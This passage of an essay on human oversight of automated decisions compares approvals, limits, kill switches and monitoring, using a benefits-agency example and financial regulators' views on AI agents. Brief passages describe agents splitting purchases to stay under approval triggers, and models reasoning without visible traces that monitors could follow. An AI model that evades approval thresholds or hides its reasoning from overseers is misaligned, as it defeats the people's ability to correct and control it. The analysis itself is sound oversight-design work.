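The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 secures both for people who work through apps. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22, the directive makes no exception for consent or contracts. This is sensible, because a driver who needs the work can't easily refuse consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

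The platform must also give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person who can discuss them. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. These rights apply even though a human made the decision.

The directive also protects the reviewers. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems and give them the authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline reviewers for overriding a decision, which removes one reason to defer to the software.

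Requiring a human decision sacrifices some accuracy and safety. If software correctly identifies a dangerous driver at three in the morning, the platform can't suspend the account until someone on duty decides to. The legislators evidently thought that losing one's livelihood through an automated decision was serious enough to justify this sacrifice, but they didn't require anyone to measure how often the human improves on the software's answer.

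### Reasons that nobody had

All of these rules depend on a person being able to give honest reasons. Suppose the fraud system weighs forty entries in a claimant's file but shows the caseworker only a score of 0.87. She confirms the flag and has to write a letter. In the file she finds a recent change of address and a late form, so she writes that the agency stopped the payment because of inconsistencies in the claimant's details. The system had flagged the claim because of wages averaged over a quarter.

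Such a rationalisation does practical harm. The claimant sends in her new lease to prove she moved, and the agency accepts it. The next month, the software flags her again because her wages haven't changed. She contested a reason that played no part in the result, and the real mistake stayed hidden from her and from everyone else whose wages the software averaged.

The caseworker may be sincere. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained their choice by pointing to features of the wrong face. The experiment involved no AI and the stakes were very low, but it suggests that people can easily give sincere reasons for a choice they never made.

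A reviewer who relies heavily on the system may have no independent reasons to give. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a machine from people who think *through* it, whose judgement couldn't have had the same content without it. If the screen highlights an entry in red and the caseworker comes to find it suspicious, she can truthfully say that the entry worried her. The claimant will take her worry, which came from the software, as a second opinion.

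Convincing reasons are useful to an agency even when they are inaccurate, and the law can make this problem worse. As the Court of Justice understands it, the right to an account of the logic "actually applied" concerns automated decisions. If the caseworker's involvement takes the case outside Article 22, the claimant may get the caseworker's explanation instead of the software's logic. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation should narrow this gap, because it covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems.

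The agency could avoid inventing reasons by using a simpler system whose logic the caseworker can follow, but that system may be less accurate. Suppose it wrongly flags 600 honest claimants a year and the opaque system wrongly flags 500. If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged by the opaque system gets the decision reversed, 450 mistakes remain. The simpler system also leaves 450 mistakes if a quarter of its 600 get a reversal, and fewer if more do. True reasons could plausibly make that much difference, because claimants would know which document to send. But reversals come late, and some people never contest the decision.

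It could also keep the opaque system and test it. The caseworker enters the claimant's wages week by week, runs the file again and sees whether the flag disappears. If it does, she can truthfully tell the claimant that different wage data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested. She still wouldn't know why the system gives wages so much weight, and she should say so in the letter. The letter would explain what produced the flag, but it wouldn't show that the flag was fair.

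### A person who can't change anything

When a person only appears to be in charge of a decision, both dignity and the honesty of the reasons given for it suffer. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish real human influence over a decision from the appearance of it.

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Seems human** | A doctor who uses a scan to make a diagnosis | A clerk who must follow the computer |
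| **Seems automated** | Hidden staff who moderate a social network | A lottery |

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call the powerless clerk a case of "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates part of an older object but no longer serves the original function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. People who see a clerk's face may expect that a good argument or an emotional appeal could succeed, as it might have when clerks had discretion, which the paper describes as a "bait-and-switch". A benefits claimant could spend her only free morning trying to persuade a caseworker who cannot restore her payment, and miss the deadline for an appeal to someone who can.

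The motor vehicle office in their example won't register a car unless the owner has a paper insurance card. Connecticut later began accepting digital cards, which the authors say made the system more forgiving but no more human. The change surely helped drivers more than a clerk's sympathy would have.

There are respectable reasons for keeping a person involved who can't change the result. Many people think that a human should deliver news of a terminal illness, however the doctors reached the prognosis. In 2019, an American family was upset when a doctor appeared on a robot's video screen to tell their relative that he was dying. The doctor was a real person, but the family missed having somebody in the room. A caseworker who tells a claimant in person that a payment has been stopped might help in the same way, as long as the claimant understands that the caseworker can't reverse the decision.

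People can also mistake a human decision for an automated one. If users believe that software deleted their posts when hidden workers did it, they will blame the algorithm and demand more human review. A benefits claimant who wrongly thinks a computer rejected her may send corrected data when she should be challenging a caseworker's judgement.

The appearance of a human decision misleads the public as well as the individual. Voters who see caseworkers at every desk don't know that software already decides who is a fraud, so they may never ask whether they want it to. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues compare the remedy to laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The agency could state at the top of the letter who made the decision, whether the person named below can change it, and, if not, who can.

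## Systems too fast or too busy for approval of each decision

A letter that names the person who made a decision is honest only if that person had time to make it. Suppose *n* decisions arrive each hour, and each needs *s* seconds of real scrutiny, meaning long enough to look at evidence that could change the answer. The number of reviewers needed is then

*n* × *s* / 3,600.

The benefits agency's 150 flags a day come to 20 an hour. If it takes ten minutes to read the payslips and phone the claimant, the agency needs 3.3 caseworkers, and it has one. She can check six flags an hour properly, or 30% of them. Even if she caught 60% of the errors in those files, she would catch only 18% of all errors, unless she could pick out the doubtful files in advance.

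She could instead give every flag three minutes, which leaves no time for phone calls. Her approval becomes a formality once she has no time to consult anything but the machine's answer. If opening a payslip takes 40 seconds, she reaches that point at 90 flags an hour. Above that rate, she has to confirm some flags based only on the machine's answer, though every file will still show her approval.

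Even 3.3 caseworkers would be too few in practice, because flags don't arrive evenly and some take longer than others. In the standard queueing model for a single reviewer who is busy a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average case waits *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) times as long as the average check takes. If checks average ten minutes, the average wait is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and more than three hours when she is busy 95% of the time. Careful review therefore requires some idle time, though managers may well see it as waste.

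More staff can handle a high volume of decisions, but they can't help when a decision loses its value before anyone can finish reviewing it. The figures below are invented.

| Work | Decisions per hour | Seconds of scrutiny | Reviewers needed | How long a decision can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud flags at the benefits agency | 20 | 600 | 3.3 | Days |
| Suspicious transfers at a bank | 2,000 | 90 | 50 | Hours |
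| Actions by 1,000 AI agents | 600,000 | 30 | 5,000 | Minutes |
| Orders from an automated trading desk | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2,778 | Less than a second |

A large bank could employ the 50 reviewers. Even if the trading desk could afford its 2,778 reviewers, they would not help, because prices would move before anyone had read an order.

### Why agents are hard to approve step by step

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as searching records or sending messages. Suppose the benefits agency gives each flagged claim to an agent that looks up the claimant, requests wage records from employers, recalculates the entitlement, drafts a letter and schedules the stop. Each claim might take 40 actions and four minutes. If a caseworker spends 30 seconds approving each action, the task takes 20 minutes longer, and she can do nothing else in the meantime.

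Her mistakes also accumulate. At the 3% false override rate used earlier, and assuming her mistakes are independent, she has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.97⁴⁰) of interrupting a faultless 40-step task at least once, so she would soon learn to stop interrupting.

A reviewer also learns little about the task from a single action. If the agent confuses two people with the same name at step three, the caseworker who approves step twenty sees a correct calculation based on the wrong person's wages. She could approve the whole plan at the start instead, but an agent is useful partly because it changes its plan when it finds new information.

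The tasks are also getting longer. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Sarah Breeden is a deputy governor of the Bank of England, which oversees the stability of Britain's financial system. She said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything an agent does, and that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that its existing frameworks were enough.

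Breeden was mostly describing what she expected to happen. She said trading firms were still using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, and shopping agents recommended purchases that people then made themselves. Technology and payment companies were working to automate the purchase itself, so that someone could tell an agent to refill the fridge.

A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, found a similar pattern. Of the 105 firms that answered its detailed questions, 80% used agents to support decisions, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Agents acted within predefined rules at 46% of firms, more than twice the 22% where they needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to let agents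 execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how many actions each kind of agent takes.

### What can replace approval of every action

An organisation can set limits in advance, require approval only for irreversible or costly actions, have people monitor the system and give them the power to stop it, or review its records afterwards. Each option preserves only some of the roles a human might fill.

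| Substitute | Roles it keeps | Roles it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Resilience, because failures stay small; accountability of whoever set the limits | Correcting errors inside the limits; adjusting to circumstances; hearing the person affected |
| Approval of irreversible or costly actions | Correction, friction and a hearing in the cases that trigger it | The same roles in every other case |
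| Monitoring with power to stop | Resilience; correcting bias, if the figures are broken down by group | Correcting single errors; hearing people; giving individual reasons |
| Review of records | Accountability; reasons, if the records show what the system used; correction of reversible errors | Preventing harm; friction |

Limits work best when something other than the agent enforces them. At a June 2026 meeting of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of people from finance, technology and universities, the co-chairs raised the idea of "execution boundaries", where the language model proposes an action and ordinary software with fixed rules determines whether it goes ahead. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that meeting also record a recommendation to keep agents' actions within clearly defined limits. The benefits agency could let its agent restore payments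 but give it no means of stopping them. That would protect claimants from an unreviewed stop even if the agent behaved unexpectedly.

Limits on each agent don't limit the total harm. Suppose a bank lets each customer's shopping agent spend up to £1,000 a day. No customer can lose more than £1,000 before somebody has a chance to notice. But if 100,000 customers use agents with the same fault, the bank's rules would allow £100 million of mistaken purchases in a day, so the bank also needs a limit on total spending by all the agents.

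Requiring human approval only for selected actions preserves more of the human roles, provided the selection is strict enough. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, issued guidance on AI in October 2026. The guidance asks firms to define triggers, based on risk, that oblige an agent to get a person's approval before it acts, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

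Triggers for approval must be rare because reviewers have limited time. If 1,000 agents take 600,000 actions an hour and each approval needs two minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 600 approvals an hour, or one action in a thousand. If the triggers instead catch one action in a hundred, the firm needs 200 reviewers, or its 20 reviewers will have only 12 seconds for each approval. Triggers must also account for running totals. An agent that needs approval for purchases above £200 could spend £900 unapproved across five smaller orders, possibly without intending to evade the rule.

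Reviewing the records afterwards is enough only for actions that the organisation can undo, such as sending a letter to an old address.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A person who can stop a system is useful only if they act before much harm is done. Together, the 1,000 agents take 10,000 actions a minute. If a fault makes 1% of those actions wrong, a supervisor who needs five minutes to notice it and stop the agents will let through 500 wrong actions. Software that stops them after one second will let through about two.

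Fast systems therefore usually need an automatic stop. A *circuit breaker* pauses activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges, for example, pause trading when prices fall too far. A *kill switch*, operated by a person or a program, shuts a system off altogether. Breeden raised the possibility of similar guardrails to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. People would still exercise judgement, but weeks earlier, when choosing the threshold.

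The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record concern that agents could shorten the time available for decisions so much that kill switches and circuit breakers would struggle to keep up. Some consortium members also questioned whether a kill switch might disrupt critical functions, for example by shutting off a system but also impeding payments across the financial system.

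This warning is serious because many people rely on payments arriving on a particular day. If a bank's agents are misdirecting one transfer in a thousand, stopping all transfers delays 999 correct payments, some of them wages, for every error it prevents. Similarly, a market-wide halt can prevent a company from selling shares that afternoon to meet a debt.

The person who can stop payments will also tend to wait until she is very sure. Stopping them causes immediate disruption that can be traced to her, while the harm from waiting may turn out to be small or be blamed on someone else. A caseworker who fears blame for overrides confirms doubtful flags for the same reason.

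A partial stop would ease both problems. The bank could block new instructions from agents, let standing orders and payroll continue, and send urgent transfers to staff. It would have to build and rehearse this in advance, and staff would need to remember how to process transfers without the system. The safe state is simpler at the benefits agency. Switching off the fraud system should leave claimants' payments running, since a few days of undetected fraud does less harm than a few days without income for every claimant.

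In June, the consortium's members proposed a four-step procedure for failures. A firm identifies the type of failure, detects it from observable signals, determines the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applies controls chosen beforehand to contain it. A supervisor with five minutes to act probably benefits most from already having the controls chosen.

### Making somebody answer for the whole system

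British regulators have responded to the limits of approval by putting more weight on overall responsibility for a system. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in December 2025 that the FCA would use its existing rules on senior managers and customers' interests to hold bosses responsible. The FCA's chief executive later said that accountability for regulated activities and outcomes "must remain clear", in a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon.

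The consortium's members reached a similar view. In February they said that keeping a human in the loop could become increasingly strained as agents moved from back offices to markets, and in June that it might not be practical everywhere. As an alternative, they suggested more testing by *wargaming*, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected inputs to see how its systems respond. The minutes record members' views, not Bank policy. Some members worked for banks that want to use agents or for technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that sell AI services, so they had a commercial interest in fewer approval steps. The reviewer-time calculation still supports their view, at least for high-volume actions.

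Like the benefits agency's director of payments, an accountable executive can answer for how much freedom the agents have and how many people watch them. But a customer whose transfer an agent wrongly blocked needs someone who can release it, and the executive doesn't do that. Data-protection law may also entitle the customer to human intervention if the decision is significant enough. A regulator that dropped the approval requirement and relied only on senior managers would keep the accountability role but lose correction and the hearing.

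Accountability within each firm also doesn't cover harm that arises between firms. Suppose twenty banks use agents built on similar models, and all the agents sell the same bonds in response to the same news. The price collapses, yet each bank's executive can show that her agents stayed within their limits. The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that risk will shift in this direction as AI moves from recommending to acting. Breeden argued that the question broadens from whether firms can use models well to whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which design choices make agents behave as a herd. Only a body over the loop that can see several firms at once can use the results.

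### Singapore's checkpoints and the weapons talks

Singapore gives approval a larger role. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. Under the framework, organisations should restrict what an agent can access before they deploy it, and define checkpoints at which a person must approve certain actions, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. The framework also includes a warning that the people at those checkpoints may succumb to automation bias.

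Its approach is close to the Financial Stability Board's risk-based triggers, and it specifies which actions still need a person, which general accountability does not. Its weakness is that the organisation chooses its own checkpoints. An agency could decide that stopping a benefit is reversible because it can repay the money later, and its agent would then stop payments without human approval. A regulator could prevent this by naming a few actions that always require approval.

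Governments have faced a harder version of the problem in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which doesn't require a person to approve each strike. They pair this wording with limits such as those on the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. A ship's commander could therefore exercise judgement by activating a missile-defence system for an hour over an empty stretch of sea.

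The commander's judgement becomes less reliable as the hour goes on, because a fishing boat may have entered the area since. The same is true of trading limits that a bank sets on a calm day. With a time limit, somebody has to look at the situation again before the system can continue. Financial firms could do the same by letting an agent's permissions expire.

The phrase "context-appropriate" also helps governments that disagree to accept the same text. The experts negotiating it work by consensus, and some states want a ban on certain weapons while others want to avoid committing themselves. As with a law that requires only "human involvement", the disagreement returns when someone has to apply the words. Limits also don't satisfy people who think a machine should never select a human as a target, however well it does so. Their objection is the strong version of the dignity argument, and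 it has more force here than in payments because no one can reverse the result or hear an appeal.

### Monitoring that fails unnoticed

A fair objection to these substitutes is that monitoring, like approval, may fail without anyone noticing. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention will record uneventful shifts, just as an attentive one would if the system were working well.

Alarms can bring back the queue that monitoring was supposed to remove. Suppose software watches the 1,000 agents and wrongly marks one sound action in a thousand as suspicious, producing about 600 false alarms an hour. At two minutes per alarm, that is enough to occupy all 20 reviewers. If the agents make six mistakes an hour and the software catches every one, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The reviewers will probably start dismissing alarms quickly. Managers can make the software less sensitive,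 but they may not find out which mistakes it then misses.

Several of these safeguards failed together at the American broker Knight Capital in August 2012. Faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that internal systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected it to the software that sent the orders. When staff tried to fix the fault, they made it worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly.

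Knight's software followed fixed rules, so an engineer can eventually reproduce what it did. Some members of the AI Consortium asked whether AI-driven trading poses new risks compared with older algorithms. Others replied that AI adds unpredictability and scale. An agent given the same instructions twice may act differently each time. The Bank of England has since become more concerned about control. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November says that recent incidents have further illustrated how hard it is to align and control individual agents and groups of them.

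Supervisors also can't assume they will be able to follow an agent's reasoning. One consortium member suggested in February that tracking a language model's reasoning could help people assess how it reached its decisions, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A bank therefore needs separate software to record what its agents did, such as which account an agent opened and how much money it sent.

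Many firms don't yet have the ongoing monitoring needed to replace approval of each decision. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in detail had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reviewed their systems periodically. If a firm without ongoing monitoring stopped approving individual actions, nobody would be in a position to notice a fault.

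Some faults are invisible even to a firm that monitors carefully. At the consortium's June discussion, members distinguished disruption that spreads within minutes of an outage from errors that build up gradually across many firms and may become apparent only when somebody compares the firms. If every bank's agents slightly undervalue the same kind of loan, each bank's figures will look normal beside its competitors'. Members suggested that firms voluntarily share their systems' outputs and report AI incidents in a standard form. But a bank that discovers an embarrassing error has a reason not to report it, so regulators may have to make reporting compulsory.

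## Resolving conflicts between roles

The benefits agency's caseworker has to catch wrong flags, listen to claimants, write honest reasons and answer for whatever goes wrong, all in three minutes a file. She can't resolve the conflicts between these jobs by trying harder, because time on the phone leaves less time to check payslips, and the manager who wants her to overrule the system may also discipline her for doing it. Somebody above her has to decide which job comes first and who does the others.

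No single author sets out a full method for this, but several proposals fit together in the following order:

1. Name the role that matters most.
2. Find out whether a person in this setting can perform it.
3. Put liability on whoever controls the outcome.
4. Give roles that interfere with each other to different people or levels.
5. If the human is there for the sake of dignity and makes decisions less accurate, state the cost.
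6. If nobody can do the job, improve the system, rely on appeals or institutional oversight, or forbid the use.

Taking the steps in this order saves work, because an agency that learns at step 2 that nobody can correct its flags doesn't have to decide who would be blamed for not correcting them.

### Putting one role first

Crootof and colleagues want regulators to settle the human's role, consider the context, and then regulate the people and the machine as one system. They accept that roles may need balancing but give no rule for choosing between them.

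One way to choose which role comes first is to imagine a caseworker who fails at one role and does the rest well. Correction comes first at the benefits agency because honest claimants lose their income if she never catches a wrong flag, however good her letters are. Catching the wrong flags prevents most of the harm, even if her letters are poor.

A short-staffed manager may treat the primary role as the only one. To prevent that, the agency should set a minimum for each of the other roles, such as giving every claimant a chance to reply before a payment stops. Once the agency has met those minimums, it can settle any remaining conflicts in favor of the primary role. If the minimums alone fill the caseworker's day, the agency needs more staff or fewer flags, because ranking the roles won't free up enough time.

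### Whether a person can do it

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that the four conditions mentioned earlier in connection with blame are the ones that make an overseer effective. The examples of failure here come from the benefits agency.

| Condition | What it means | How the caseworker could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | She clears a flag, but an overnight update restores it |
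| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it | Her screen shows a score but no wages |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | By the hundredth file she can't concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | She wants what the role requires | Her bonus depends on how many payments she stops |

They call a button that seems to do something but doesn't a "pseudo-option". Intentions are the hardest of the four to design for. Faas and colleagues concede that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, but think that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

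Sterz and her co-authors also argue that the first three conditions make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the agency excuses the caseworker because she couldn't have known that a flag was wrong, it also admits that she wasn't overseeing that flag effectively, so it can't point to her as proof that the system was safe.

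The four conditions describe what a person is able to do, not how well she does it. A caseworker could satisfy all of them and still dismiss so many correct flags that her review adds errors. Sterz and colleagues admit that words such as "sufficient" are vague and leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The conditions are therefore more useful for working out why a reviewer is failing than for showing that she is succeeding.

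In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, proposes two stages of *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show that empirical evidence supports the form of human oversight it plans. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Without this process, Green argues, a reviewer who can't do the job gives false reassurance and helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green also says that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

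An evidence requirement works badly for rare disasters. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer, received a computer warning of incoming American missiles. He decided, against his orders, that it was probably a false alarm, and he was right. Measuring his average detection rate beforehand could not have shown how valuable his judgment would be that day. When failures are that rare, rehearsals may be the best evidence available, and a regulator could accept them for a person who serves as an extra safeguard, but it shouldn't accept them as a reason to approve a less reliable machine.

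The requirement also favours an agency's existing practice, since nobody asked caseworkers to prove their accuracy before the software arrived. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than a simple risk score. A fair version of Green's test would therefore compare the caseworker and the system working together against each working alone.

Before concluding that a person can't do the job, the agency could make the job easier. Chiodo and colleagues sort human involvement by how much the person can change. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the machine finish or stop it. In an *endpoint action*, the person makes the final choice, and in an *involved interaction*, the person and the machine exchange work repeatedly. They note that one published set of designs has the person correct the machine's work but never abandon the task. Correcting the work requires a reviewer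 as capable as the machine, when it might be enough for the reviewer to notice that something is wrong. The benefits caseworker could have a third button, marked "can't tell", that keeps the payment going and sends the claimant a request for a payslip.

### Repairing review or moving away from it

These authors disagree about how much effort individual review deserves. Sterz and colleagues warn against discarding what is useful in it before anyone has made clear what effective oversight is. Crootof and her co-authors think review can work if regulators design the whole system around it, and they point to older American safety law for examples.

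The rules for automatic train control are the most detailed. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, give timely feedback about what the automation did and why, and use no more than seven colours in displays. Companies must write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. The nuclear regulator's guidelines on control rooms and other interfaces run to 563 pages. For some medical devices, the FDA requires tests with users but leaves most of the design to the manufacturer.

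No 563-page specification exists for the benefits caseworker's job. Her job may be harder to specify than a train driver's, because a wrongly stopped payment can look exactly like a correctly stopped one, whereas a crash is obvious. Crootof and colleagues accept that the regulation needed to make a human in the loop succeed may not be worthwhile.

That makes their position closer to Green's than it first appears. Green would allow a reviewer if there were evidence that the reviewer helps, and they would allow a regulator not to require one. They still disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether the reviewer helps. Green would keep the agency from adopting the system, whereas the others would go ahead with it and improve the reviewer's working conditions. Green's answer seems better for a state agency that can cut off someone's income, because claimants can't go to a different agency.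 It is less convincing for a hospital where radiologists already read every scan and the software provides a second opinion.

### Liability where the control is

A reviewer can have formal control over a decision but very little in practice. Before prescribing certain painkillers, doctors in many American states must consult an algorithm that scores the patient's risk of misusing opioids. The company behind one such score, NarxCare, insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags cancer patients, among others, and its errors are likely to stand because the doctor who could correct them would face that risk personally. Crootof and colleagues call this a double bind and hold the organisation responsible for keeping people out of it.

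The benefits agency should therefore ask what would happen to the caseworker if she overrode the system in good faith and turned out to be wrong. If she would be reprimanded, she doesn't have the control set out in her job description.

Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. The agency could ask for a one-line reason whichever way she decides, so that disagreeing with the system takes no longer than agreeing with it.

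Matching liability to control has its own weakness, because it rewards people for giving up control. A manager could take away the caseworker's power to clear flags and then argue that neither of them controlled the result. The rule therefore has to cover whoever could have given her that power, as well as whoever had it at the time. Sterz and her co-authors allow for this, since in their account two people can be responsible for the same risk, but they warn against treating their moral definition as a legal one.

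### Which roles one person can hold

Crootof and colleagues treat it as normal for one human to fill several roles. Sterz and colleagues are more worried that the roles will conflict. In their example, a human resources manager must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent an AI from treating applicants unfairly. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she can't do both jobs well, and wanting to succeed at one makes her a poor choice for the other.

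Baum and Laux go furthest, because they don't count a required approval as oversight at all, though they let one person do both jobs when nobody else is available. (Baum is also one of the authors of the Sterz paper, so the two warnings aren't independent.)

It is easier to judge whether two roles interfere by looking at the work they involve than by looking at their labels. Correcting and explaining go together fairly well, because a caseworker who knows she must write a true reason is more likely to open the payslip. Correcting flags fits poorly with meeting a target for closed files. Approving flags also fits poorly with judging whether the approvals were any good, since the caseworker would be assessing her own work.

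Separating the roles takes more staff, and each person may assume that the other is being careful. A second checker who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. For small offices with nobody to spare, Baum and Laux suggest software that shows the reviewer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. At the benefits agency, it could warn her when she is about to confirm a flag even though the wages on the payslip don't match those in the system's calculation. They don't claim that this removes the conflict, and an inaccurate benchmark would make the warnings unreliable.

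If the agency can separate only two roles, it should have different people decide cases and judge the overall results. A caseworker can't detect a faulty formula from a single case file, and the manager who bought the software has a reason not to look for one.

### Stating what dignity costs

Crootof and her co-authors call it "debatably worthwhile" to keep a human in the loop for the sake of dignity when accuracy suffers, and "probably problematic" to keep one there to absorb liability. People can debate whether dignity justifies the loss of accuracy only if they know how large that loss is.

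In the earlier figures, a caseworker who reviewed only the 1,000 most doubtful flags left 401 wrong decisions a year, and one who reviewed all 10,000 left 585. An agency that wants a person to decide every case should publish that difference of 184 wrong decisions and say whom it affects. Under full review, 80 fewer honest claimants lose their payments, but the agency pays 264 more claims that it should have stopped.

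A legislature can read that 264 claims are affected and still decide to keep the human. Someone who believes that a machine should never judge a person may find this accounting offensive because it seems to put a price on a claimant's dignity, but the same claims are affected whether or not anyone publishes the number. The harder problem is that the number may not exist, as with parole. In that case, a report should say that the loss of accuracy is unknown and give a range if there is one.

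### When no person can do the job

Sometimes the reviewer has no evidence beyond what the machine has, or the decision is complete before anyone can read it. When a system is too unreliable to use without a human, and the human can't make up for its faults, Green's advice is essentially to improve the system or stop using it.

Improving the system should come first, because it helps people whom no reviewer would have helped. Suppose 300 of the agency's 500 wrong flags come from averaging wages over a quarter. Switching to weekly wage records would remove all 300, while the caseworker removes 200 by reviewing everything.

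Appeals correct fewer errors than their success rate suggests. Suppose 300 honest claimants lose their payments. If a quarter of them appeal and four-fifths of those succeed, 60 get their money back and 240 don't. The people who don't appeal may well be those least able to cope with the loss. An appeal is a reasonable substitute for review only when correcting the harm can wait and the agency makes appealing easy.

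Institutional overseers can ask whether the agency should have the system at all, which neither a reviewer nor a tribunal can do. Green would weigh how much discretion the decision requires against how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable program might compare wage records with claim dates, since that takes little discretion, but it shouldn't make a finding of fraud, because deciding whether someone meant to deceive takes a great deal of it.

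Institutions also fail. A committee can approve a bad system because it saves money, and members of the public who review the plan may care more about fraud than about claimants. Democratic approval therefore shouldn't replace a claimant's right to challenge the decision in her own case, though it does at least leave a record of who approved the system and on what evidence.

Banning a use of AI makes sense when none of these measures would reduce the harm to a tolerable level. Anyone considering a ban has to compare the system with whatever would replace it. A ban would not protect anyone if it returned the decisions to overworked caseworkers with higher error rates.

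### When roles still collide

Some conflicts will remain after all six steps. The three tie-breakers suggested here are judgements, and no study shows that agencies using them make better decisions.

The first priority should be preventing harm that nobody can undo. An agency can recover at least some of the money it pays to a fraudulent claimant, but it can't undo an eviction caused by stopping someone's payments. So when careful checking conflicts with a quick decision, the agency should keep paying until the check is finished.

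If that doesn't settle the matter, the role that protects whoever bears the consequences of an error should take priority, especially if they had no say in whether the system was used. The agency, not the claimants, chose the fraud software, and it can spread the cost of a mistake across its whole budget.

After that, an overseer should give up the role that somebody can still perform later. A caseworker with ten minutes left should look for the payslip and write the full explanation tomorrow, because a late explanation is still useful. This applies only if the later remedy is real, so the right to an appeal that takes nine months does not justify skipping a check today.

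Child protection shows the limits of these rules. Leaving a child in danger and removing a child who was safe can both do permanent damage, and the child is the one harmed either way, so the first two tie-breakers don't settle the conflict. The third helps a little in an emergency, because a court can review a removal within days but can't help a child who has died. Outside emergencies it would be a bad rule, because it would justify removing almost any child.

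### What the benefits agency decides

The agency puts correction first and guarantees every claimant a chance to reply. It also decides that nobody should lose an income until a person has looked at the file, even when the system's confidence is high.

The caseworker can use her own judgement on the 1,000 most doubtful flags. For the other 9,000, the agency adopts the stricter rule suggested earlier, under which she needs outside evidence, such as a payslip, to overrule the system. For these 9,000, the agency expects that her false override rate will fall to 0.5% and that she will catch 30% of the wrong flags. That is a little less than before, because some honest claimants won't find the right document.

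| Arrangement | Honest claimants who lose payments | Claims wrongly cleared | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Doubtful flags only | 380 | 21 | 401 |
| All flags, same rule for each | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| All flags, outside evidence needed for the 9,000 | 320 | 65 | 385 |

The last arrangement produces the fewest mistakes but isn't the cheapest. At the agency's valuations, reviewing the 9,000 confident flags prevents €180,000 of harm to honest claimants, wrongly clears €44,000 worth of claims and costs €180,000 in staff time. The agency therefore pays a net €44,000 a year, or about €5 a flag, to have a person look before anyone's payment stops, and it publishes that figure. If tests show that the reviewer catches fewer than 22% of the wrong flags among the 9,000, the policy also reduces accuracy, and the agency has to say so.

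It then assigns the work.

| Job | Who does it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or clear each flag | Caseworker | Ten minutes on average, authority to clear a flag alone, and a "can't tell" button |
| Explain the decision | The same caseworker | She reruns the file with corrected wages and reports what changed the result |
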